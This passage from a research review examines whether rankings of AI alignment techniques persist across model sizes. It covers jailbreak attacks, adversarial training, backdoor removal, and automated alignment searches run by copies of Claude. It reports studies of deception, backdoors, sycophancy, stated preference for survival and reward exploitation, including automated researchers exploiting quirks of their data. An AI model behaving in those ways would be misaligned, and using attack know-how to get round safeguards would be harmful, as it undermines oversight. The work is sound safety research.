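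Even if that gap closed at a larger size, the methods might still rank the same under attack, because a model has to keep checking for harmful text as well as recognise it, and the post-training-only models more often stopped checking. A smaller gap would still weaken the case for labelling a whole pretraining corpus. For larger models, the researchers suggest labelling only a later portion of the corpus.

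Li, Tang and colleagues did not compare their method across sizes with the main alternatives, which are to filter unsafe text out of the pretraining data or rewrite it. They tested all three in an artificial world of invented drugs and side effects, using only a 135-million-parameter design. Prefilling attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time after filtering, 43.0% after rewriting and 7.6% with their safety labels. They also compared their method with SafeLM, a model trained on filtered and rewritten text, but only at 1.7 billion parameters. SafeLM was trained on six times as much pretraining text and had different post-training, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

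### Two recipes for adversarial training

Adversarial training repeatedly attacks a model and retrains it with the attacked examples added to its training data. Howe and colleagues applied it to classifiers built from Pythia, a family of models pretrained on the same text in the same order. Larger classifiers needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks. But attacks also improved with more computing power, and did so faster than the defence, so scale did not shift the advantage to the defender.

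Canale reanalysed their published data, which cover eight model sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters and two recipes, one that trains against GCG and one that trains against RandomToken, a weaker attack. Canale set a target of reducing GCG's success rate to 10%. On spam detection, all 16 runs trained against GCG reached the target. None of the classifiers trained against RandomToken reached it at any size, and their lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

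The order of the two recipes therefore held over a roughly 340-fold range of model sizes. This is weaker evidence of a stable ranking than the range suggests, because the winning recipe included training on the same attack used for testing. The order might be different, or might change with size, against an attack that neither recipe included in training.

### Reversals measured on ordinary tasks

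Some widely used post-training methods change rank order as models grow. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares them on models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, measuring task accuracy, not safety. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, while limiting how far it moves from a reference copy of the original model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference copy.

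At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT was the best of five alignment techniques, with an accuracy of 54.4%, and SimPO was the worst, with 38.7%. SimPO was still behind at 3 billion but was the best at 7 billion. From 3 to 7 billion, SimPO's accuracy rose by 78.9 points and SFT's by 58.4, so the difference between them shifted by 20.5 points while the model grew only 2.3 times larger. In the transfer bound from earlier, D must therefore be at least 20.5 points for this pair.

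The scores at 3 billion are odd, however.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.0% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 16.0% | 83.9% |

Both methods did worse at 3 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion, which suggests that something besides size, possibly the format of the models' answers, lowered those scores. The reversal does not depend on the 3-billion-parameter results alone, because SFT also led DPO and SimPO at 1.5 billion. The models at 3 billion and 7 billion used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters. LoRA is unlikely to explain the change, since it gave nearly the same scores as full training at 3 billion.

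The order can also change with the number of training examples, which is the kind of scale the consistency theorems cover. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives accuracies on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on 100, 500 or 7,500 examples. The comparison also includes RFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to the same problem.

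| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67–71% | 74% | 78% |
| SFT | 44% | 61% | 72% |
| GRPO | 49% | 70% | 48% |
| RFT | 52% | 49% | 47% |

GRPO rises and then falls. According to the paper, it increasingly trains on problems the model has already solved, while every attempt at the unsolved ones fails, leaving no difference between answers to learn from. Three of the six pairs of methods reverse order between 100 and 7,500 examples, so decision accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Choosing the leader at 100 examples would still result in no regret, because DPO leads at all three sizes.

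Neither comparison measured safety. Developers also use SFT and DPO to train models to refuse harmful requests, so a similar reversal is plausible there, but accuracy on problems does not show whether or where it would occur.

### When the measure decides the order

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about fine-tuning and safety can change with the benchmark and with the automatic judge that scores the answers. Fine-tuned models sometimes write incoherent text, which automatic judges score unreliably. The paper also notes that no one has yet systematically compared methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning, even though some are highly cited.

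Small models probably produce more incoherent text, which affects comparisons across sizes. Under the GCG attack on DirectHarm4, the 1.7-billion-parameter model without safety labels failed to refuse 90% of requests but gave harmful answers to only 21%. Many of its other answers may have been irrelevant or meaningless. A larger model with the same refusal rate might answer more of the requests competently. Safety would then appear to fall with size when measured by harmful answers but stay the same when measured by refusals.

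If a judge mislabels the same proportion of answers for every technique, the measured differences between techniques shrink but their order stays the same, as long as the judge is right more often than wrong. If the proportions differ, the order can reverse. Suppose 20% of answers are truly harmful under technique A and 15% under technique B, but B produces less coherent text, so the judge mislabels 5% of A's answers and 20% of B's. The measured harmful-answer rates are then 23% for A and 29% for B, which makes the safer technique look worse. If B's text becomes coherent on a larger model, B will appear to overtake A even if the true rates are the same as before.

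Human ratings do not remove this problem. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) asked three people to label each of 1,000 answers and compared the labels with those of Llama Guard, an automatic judge. Excluding answers that people marked as uncertain, the judge agreed with individual raters 78% of the time on average. The raters agreed with each other 75% of the time. This supports using the judge in place of a person, but a lead of one or two points is still hard to interpret when raters disagree on a quarter of the answers.

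### Surveys that disagree about size

Two large surveys from 2026 tested finished models and reached different conclusions about size. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) attacked 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. For each model, they took the most successful of several attacks on each of five test sets and averaged the results. They found no general relation between size and safety. Larger models were more vulnerable in most families, including GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama, but safer in the Gemma family.

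*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models. Within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the overall score rose steeply with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. For Qwen3.5, the score was 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters, 73.4 at 4 billion and 76.3 at 27 billion.

The surveys conflict less than these summaries suggest. The first has no models below 3 billion parameters, so it misses most of the range where the second found improvement. The surveys also measure different things. The *aiXamine* score averages nine areas, including factual accuracy, the security of generated code, privacy and unnecessary refusals. The next table gives some of the scores behind Qwen3.5's overall result. Higher scores are better.

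| Area | 4 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| Safety alignment | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Fairness and bias | 59.3 | 71.2 |
| Privacy | 51.0 | 48.4 |

The two areas closest to attack success hardly changed between these sizes, and fairness accounts for nearly half of the overall gain. The jailbreak scores were also close to 100, which left little room for improvement. On a harder attack, either model could score higher.

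Even on one test set, the effect of size can depend on whether the model answers directly or reasons at length first. Some Qwen3 models can do either, and Li, Zhen and colleagues measured both modes on SorryBench. They counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was harmful.

| Mode | Attack success, Qwen3-8B | Attack success, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 8.8% | 7.0% |
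| Reasoning first | 15.6% | 21.9% |

The larger model was slightly safer than the smaller one when it answered directly and less safe when it reasoned first. Answering directly was safer at both sizes, but the gap grew from 7 points to 15. When a different attack was used, in which the attacker wrote the beginning of the response, reasoning usually made models safer because they could reconsider the harmful plan before answering.

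### Why comparisons across families cannot isolate scale

Models from different families differ in much more than size. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model from one company has an attack success rate 10 points lower than an 8-billion-parameter model from another. Size might account for all 10 points, or it might have raised the rate by 5 points while better safety training lowered it by 15. The difference between the two models is not enough to separate these effects. Adding more families does not solve the problem if companies put more effort into making their largest models safe. Li, Zhen and colleagues acknowledge that the safety data, methods and effort behind the families they tested are not comparable.

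Training alone can change a model's safety more than most differences in size do. Developers sometimes improve a model's reasoning by distillation, which trains it on the written reasoning of a stronger model. After distillation from DeepSeek-R1, the success rate of one attack on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 7.9% to 58.6%, with no change in the number of parameters. On another test, Deniz and colleagues found that distillation cut a model's robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6.

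Release dates also make it harder to isolate the effect of model size. A 14-billion-parameter Mistral model released in December 2025 had a much lower attack success rate than a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released in September 2023. The larger size may explain the difference, but so may the two additional years Mistral had to improve its safety training.

Comparing sizes within one model family removes some of these differences, but models in a family are not always built the same way. The Qwen2.5 models differ in architecture and pretraining settings across sizes. The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started from a mixture of Qwen and Llama models, only some of which had already been trained to follow instructions. A trend across sizes in the distilled models could therefore come from differences between their starting models.

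Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they applied DPO safety training to two sizes each of Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. Training on about 2,000 examples lowered attack success by 10% to 30%, and the effect varied strongly with both model size and family. But size is only one possible cause of the differences in this one technique's benefit, because the developers had already given each model their own safety training, and the researchers built a separate training set for each model from its own unsafe answers.

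The cleanest design is to train a model with every technique at every size, using the same data and starting procedure, as in the comparison of safety labels. Experiments on techniques applied after pretraining can start from the Pythia models instead, which takes less compute. Neither design removes every other difference between sizes, because a learning rate that suits one size may work poorly at another.

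### The effort needed to reach a safety target

Instead of giving every model the same training and measuring its safety, Canale proposes fixing a safety target and measuring how much training each model needs to reach it. The proposal models that effort as

effort = a · N^α,

where N is the number of parameters and the exponent α says how fast the effort grows. If the budget for alignment grows in proportion to N, an exponent below 1 means that the effort takes a shrinking share of it. With α = 0.6, for example, a model ten times larger needs four times the effort, which is 40% of the previous share.

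Canale first collected what earlier studies had reported for each kind of risk. Most of those studies compared two to five model sizes within one family. The table lists some of the findings.

| Risk | Worse with size | Better with size | Flat or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Larger models need fewer harmful examples in the prompt | RLHF models are harder to attack (2.7 to 52 billion) | No relation within families (7 to 70 billion) |
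| Poisoned training data | Larger models are more susceptible (1.5 to 72 billion) | None listed | Safeguards are fragile, with no reported size trend |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) | Larger models are more sycophantic | One related fault, relying on language shortcuts, fell from 27.5% to 4.7% (7 to 72 billion) | Common across assistants |
| Truthfulness | The largest pretrained models were least truthful | Larger models are more accurate with a suitable prompt | Accuracy rises but honesty does not |
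| Deception and backdoors | Backdoors persist most in the largest models | Deception missed by a lie detector fell from 34% to 14% (1 to 405 billion) | None listed |
| Exploiting flawed rewards | More capable agents often do it more | A 6.9-billion model did it less than a 1-billion model | Weak dependence on size in one study |
| Alignment tax | None listed | A cost below about 10 billion, a gain at 13 and 52 billion | No size dependence on one test |

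Most of these entries follow one behaviour or one technique, so they describe changes in the size or sign of an effect, not changes in how techniques rank. They also show why no single trend describes alignment as a whole.

Canale then preregistered the analysis plans and estimated exponents. The estimate for adversarial training comes from the Pythia data. For the other risks, Canale fine-tuned small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 models and counted the training examples needed to bring the rate of unwanted answers down to the target without lowering the score on a test of general knowledge by more than two points. The computation needed per example is proportional to model size, so an exponent of 1 means that models of all sizes need the same number of examples.

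| Correction | Largest model (parameters) | Exponent | Interval | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting GCG in spam detection | 2.6 billion | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| False answers | 72 billion | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Stated preference for power, wealth or survival | 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 | Undetermined |
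| Backdoor with a known trigger | 14 billion | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor with an unknown trigger | 14 billion | Not estimable | None | Undetermined |

The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for several analyses at once. A backdoor here is a planted behavior in which the model gives a hostile reply whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size, but when the trigger was unknown, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

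A risk that grows with model size can still be easy to correct. Before any correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 96% in the largest, but the number of examples needed to correct this tendency did not clearly rise or fall with size. False answers fell from 53% to 12% over the same range, so the largest model started close to the 10% target, which accounts for much of its apparent advantage. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from about 0.1 to 0.57.

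The sycophancy estimate depended heavily on a single training run. The first run at 72 billion parameters reached its target only at the last check, so the number of examples needed seemed to rise steeply at the largest size. Two more runs at that size reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, like the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, and most of the apparent increase disappeared.

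The verdicts describe the tested range of sizes as a whole and may not hold beyond it. For stated preferences, the exponent was 0.48 across all the Qwen2.5 models but 0.71 without those below 3 billion parameters. In a second fit, it was about 0.99 for the largest model, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33. A repeat on Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters gave the same two "scaling helps" verdicts, but the verdict for stated preferences depended on the smallest model. The questions offered only two answers, so the training may partly have taught the models the format. Canale's single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it makes no claim about current frontier models.

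The Qwen experiments used one training method per risk, so their exponents can't be used to rank alignment techniques. The same approach could rank two techniques if researchers measured both. Suppose technique A needs N^0.9 units of effort and technique B needs 3 · N^0.5, with N in billions of parameters. A needs less effort for models smaller than 3^(1/0.4), or about 16 billion parameters, and B needs less for larger ones. If B's exponent were uncertain by ±0.15, which is slightly more precise than Canale's estimates for stated preferences, the crossing point could be anywhere from about 7 billion to 81 billion.

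## Alignment methods chosen at one model size and used at another

After choosing an alignment method on a small model, researchers often use it to train a larger model and see whether it still helps. They can't tell whether the ranking has changed unless they also test some of the competing methods at the larger size.

Suppose the chosen method cuts a small model's rate of harmful answers from 40% to 20%, and a large model's from 40% to 25%. Its benefit shrinks from 20 points to 15. If a rival that did worse on the small model cuts the large model's rate to 24%, the ranking reverses, but the regret is only 1 point. If the rival cuts the rate to 10%, the regret is 15 points. Researchers who tested only the chosen method would see 25% in both cases, so they couldn't tell how large the regret was.

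A persistent benefit limits regret, because no other method can reduce the rate of harmful answers below zero. Here regret can't exceed 25 points. If the chosen method had left only 2% of answers harmful, regret could be at most 2 points, and the ranking would hardly matter.

### From a 4-billion-parameter student to Claude Sonnet 4

In the search that Anthropic reported in April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong student model with a weak teacher. The student was a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was an older Qwen model with 0.5 billion. The teacher judged which of two chat answers was better, and the student learned from those judgements. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered,

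(student's performance − teacher's performance) / (ceiling − teacher's performance),

where the ceiling is the performance of the same student trained on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean a student that was right about 65% of the time, and a score of 0.97 would mean 79%.

In the main result, two human researchers scored 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the copies of Claude scored 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic then tried the copies' two best methods on other tasks. The best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on maths and made coding worse. The two methods kept their order across all three tasks, although the size of the benefit varied a great deal.

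The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method gained only 0.5 points on Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was not statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the method had no effect. If the standard error were 1 point, for example, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.5.

Model size is only one possible reason for the disappointing result. The model family also changed, from Qwen to Claude, and the experiment moved to Anthropic's production training system. According to The Decoder, Anthropic suspects that the way the production model expresses preferences may have contributed. Anthropic also warns that its automated researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given, and suggests letting them test ideas on several data sets during the search. Anthropic gives no parameter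 count for Sonnet 4, so the size ratio is unknown.

The trial on Sonnet 4 included only one idea, so nobody knows whether the winner would still have beaten the human-tuned method, which it had led by 0.74 on the small student. The trial found no clear sign that the benefit persisted.

### Ten methods carried to larger models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report a broader and more successful test. They studied ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the procedure was as follows:

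1. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.
2. A separate program scored every trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and disqualified methods that clearly reduced general ability.
3. The researchers took the leading methods and kept the one with the highest score on a further benchmark, which the copies of Claude had never seen.
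4. They applied this method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and compared the result with the same larger model before training.

On the further benchmark, the gain persisted on the larger model for all ten failures. The larger models also generally did better under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model scores the replies. The Petri result is stronger evidence because the researchers had used the further benchmark to choose the method, but did not use Petri to select anything.

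The way these methods work may have helped them transfer. About 74% of the methods proposed used text that the target model had written. Such a method can generate new training examples for each model it is applied to, so some of the adjustment to a larger model may happen automatically. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Searching on several benchmarks probably helped too. When Chen and colleagues searched on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model is processing), the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. All three results came from the same model, so a method can fail to transfer even when model size stays the same. The April search also optimised a single score on one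 kind of task, which may have contributed to its failure on Sonnet 4, although its best method carried over to maths and partly to coding.

The results on larger models compare only one method per failure with the untrained model, leaving out the other leading methods and the 30 ideas that human researchers had submitted for seven of the failures. On the small models, the best automated method beat the best human idea for all seven, though its score was the best of about 150 and so partly reflects luck. The study doesn't show whether that lead holds on a larger model.

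### How much a wrong choice would cost

The ceiling on regret is more informative for some failures than for others. Anthropic reports that the automated methods closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap on the small models, with sycophancy at the bottom of the range. Another method could therefore have closed at most 4 percentage points more of the gap for the failure at the top of the range, but up to 74 points more for sycophancy. Subtracting the share closed on each larger model from 100% would give the ceiling for that model.

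Chen and colleagues also collected some direct evidence on how much choosing a weaker method matters. For two failures, they ranked the methods by benchmark score and used Petri to audit four from different parts of the ranking, with 100 conversations per method on the small models. Lower scores are safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
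| 1st percentile of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Method chosen | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the ranking did about as well as the chosen one. It scored slightly better on deception, but well within the margin of error. The method at the 1st percentile was worse than no training at all on deception, and only slightly better than no training on prompt injection. If larger models show the same pattern, the leading methods could change order and choosing the former leader would lose little performance. But this evidence covers only four methods for each of two failures, and Chen and colleagues did not repeat the audit across the ranking on larger models.

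Rankings can also depend on the test. In a separate search on sycophancy, the copies of Claude could train only methods that a judge model had rated as sufficiently novel. The winning method beat the ordinary search's method on the benchmarks used for searching but did worse under Petri, even though the target model was the same in both cases. An apparent reversal between two model sizes could therefore come from a change of test.

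### Searching on the large model itself

A developer who has the resources may avoid the transfer problem by running the search on the target model itself. Chen and colleagues did this with an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

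Sonnet 5 compared its candidates on the checkpoint itself, so this trial did not test transfer from a small model to a production model, and a reversal between model sizes could not affect the choice. One remaining risk is that the same Petri audit guided the search and supplied the final score, which covers only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the checkpoint is still a proxy for the model after later training.

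Two more direct searches, on open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, give an idea of the compute required. Each used twelve copies of Claude with eight GPUs apiece for seven days, or about 16,000 GPU-hours if all the GPUs stayed busy, and the searches scored only 340 and 227 submissions. Training 150 methods on a small model for half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, or 750 for ten failures.

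These searches can't show whether the methods chosen on small models were the right ones, because they started over with different candidates and a different scoring system. To measure regret, the researchers would have to apply the method chosen on a small model to one of these large models and score it alongside the winner of the direct search.

### One recipe at 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters

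O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, carried a method in both directions from the size at which they had tuned it. The method is meant for training data that mix useful lessons with bad behaviour, and it tries to stop the bad behaviour from spreading:

1. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, the model reads invented documents about AI systems that misbehave in one special context and behave well everywhere else. A newly created token marks that context.
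2. The model learns to hold conversations from ordinary examples that never mention the token.
3. The researchers train it on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in the instructions at the start of each conversation.
4. They test the model without the token.

Ideally, the model will associate the bad advice with the special context and give it only there. At 120 billion parameters, this worked fairly well. The model gave risky advice in 21% of test answers, compared with 49% for a model that had not read the special documents. On broader tests for misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%.

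The same approach did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters, a quarter of the size of the model used for tuning. At 550 billion, about 4.6 times the tuning model's size, it significantly reduced broader misalignment but made no notable difference to risky advice. These changes in model size are similar to the largest ones in the study by Chen and colleagues.

It is too early to conclude that the method works only on medium-sized models, because O'Brien and colleagues optimised the amount and type of midtraining data only at 120 billion parameters. At that size, 10 million tokens of special documents had little effect, 300 million worked best, and with 1.8 billion the rate of risky advice was back up to 38%. If the best amount depends on model size, 300 million tokens could be wrong for the other two models. The learning rate may have been wrong as well. The published recipe gives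 a single maximum learning rate for midtraining, and the only adjustment it lists for other model sizes is how to divide the work among processors.

O'Brien and colleagues infer that size is probably not the main factor, since the method did best at the middle size. An effect that really peaked there would produce the same results, but tuning is the simpler explanation because it predicts the best results at the size where the method was tuned. Retuning the method at 30 billion and 550 billion parameters would help settle the question.

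This study also has some evidence about whether rankings change with model size. O'Brien and colleagues made alternative sets of documents in which the special context had nothing to do with unsafe behaviour. In one set, the AI related every question to baking. At 120 billion parameters, documents about unsafe behaviour reduced risky advice by an average of 31.5 points, while the alternatives reduced it by 9.3. At 550 billion, that lead of roughly 22 points had disappeared and the two kinds performed about equally well, so choosing the documents about unsafe behaviour based on the smaller model would have caused little regret.

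The main rival, inoculation prompting, needs no special documents. It adds an instruction to the risky-advice training saying that the model is supposed to give harmful advice, then removes the instruction when the model is used. At 120 billion parameters, it reduced risky advice more than midtraining did and was about as good on the broader tests. The discussion of the other two sizes does not mention inoculation prompting, so it is unclear whether retuned midtraining would outperform it on a larger model.

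### What the three transfers tested

| | Weak-to-strong training | Ten alignment failures | Inoculation midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size where researchers chose the method | 4 billion | 2 to 7 billion | 120 billion |
| Size of the other model, relative to that | Unknown | 1.8 to 4.7 times | 0.25 and 4.6 times |
| Candidates carried over | 1 | 1 for each failure | Several sets of documents for one technique |
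| What else changed | Model family and training system | Probably the training examples, where the model writes its own | Suitability of the settings, which were tuned at one size |
| Did the benefit persist? | No clear benefit | Yes | Not consistently at 30 billion, partly at 550 billion |
| Did the order persist? | Not tested | Not tested | One lead disappeared at 550 billion |
| Was regret small? | Not tested | Not tested at the larger size | Apparently, between two kinds of document |

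Across the three studies, success does not track the ratio between model sizes. A ratio of about 4.6 gave a clear benefit in one study and a mixed result in another. The number of other things that changed along with size seems a better guide, but with three studies this is only a guess. Each study measures external validity for its own pair of models and recipe, and provides little evidence about others.

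### A direct test of the ranking

To find out whether a ranking persists, researchers would need to carry several finalists to the larger model:

1. Choose two models of different sizes from one family, with training as similar as possible.
2. Keep several finalists from the search on the smaller model. Add the strongest outside method and an untreated model.
3. Tune every finalist at both sizes, with the same number of trials for each. At the larger size, also run each one with its old settings.
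4. Repeat the final runs with several random seeds.
5. Score all the models on the same new test cases, using a measure fixed in advance.
6. Report the differences between finalists at each size, and the regret from using the small-scale winner on the larger model.

Running each finalist on the large model with both its old settings and retuned ones separates the effect of size from the effect of tuning. Method A might beat method B on the small model but lose on the large one when both keep their old settings. If A wins again after both are retuned, the reversal came from the settings. A developer who can't retune on the large model would still want to know about the reversal.

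Repeated seeds are needed because two runs of the same method can differ noticeably. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their 120-billion-parameter model on a new sample of documents, the rate of risky advice was 26% instead of 21%. In their reinforcement learning experiments, inoculation prompting contained the bad behaviour in some runs and failed in at least one, while midtraining on a mixture of unsafe topics succeeded every time. Comparing one run of each could have shown either a tie or a clear win for midtraining.

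Suppose results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, and A is truly 5 points better than B. With one run of each, B will look better about 12% of the time. With five runs of each, this falls to less than 1%. Detecting a change in the lead between model sizes is harder, because the estimate combines the uncertainty at both sizes. Even with five runs per method at each size, the lead would have to change by more than about 5 points to be distinguishable from noise.

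This takes little compute when runs are as small as those of Chen and colleagues. With four finalists, eight tuning trials each and five final runs each, the small model needs 52 runs, or 26 GPU-hours at half an hour per run. The larger model needs 72 runs, because each finalist also gets five runs with its old settings. If training time grows in proportion to model size, that is about 170 GPU-hours on a model 4.7 times larger. The same 72 runs of inoculation midtraining at 120 billion parameters would take about 50,000 GPU-hours, since each full run takes roughly 690. Two finalists, with four tuning trials each and three seeds each for the old and new settings, would reduce the total to about 14,000 GPU-hours, but could reveal only a large change in the lead.
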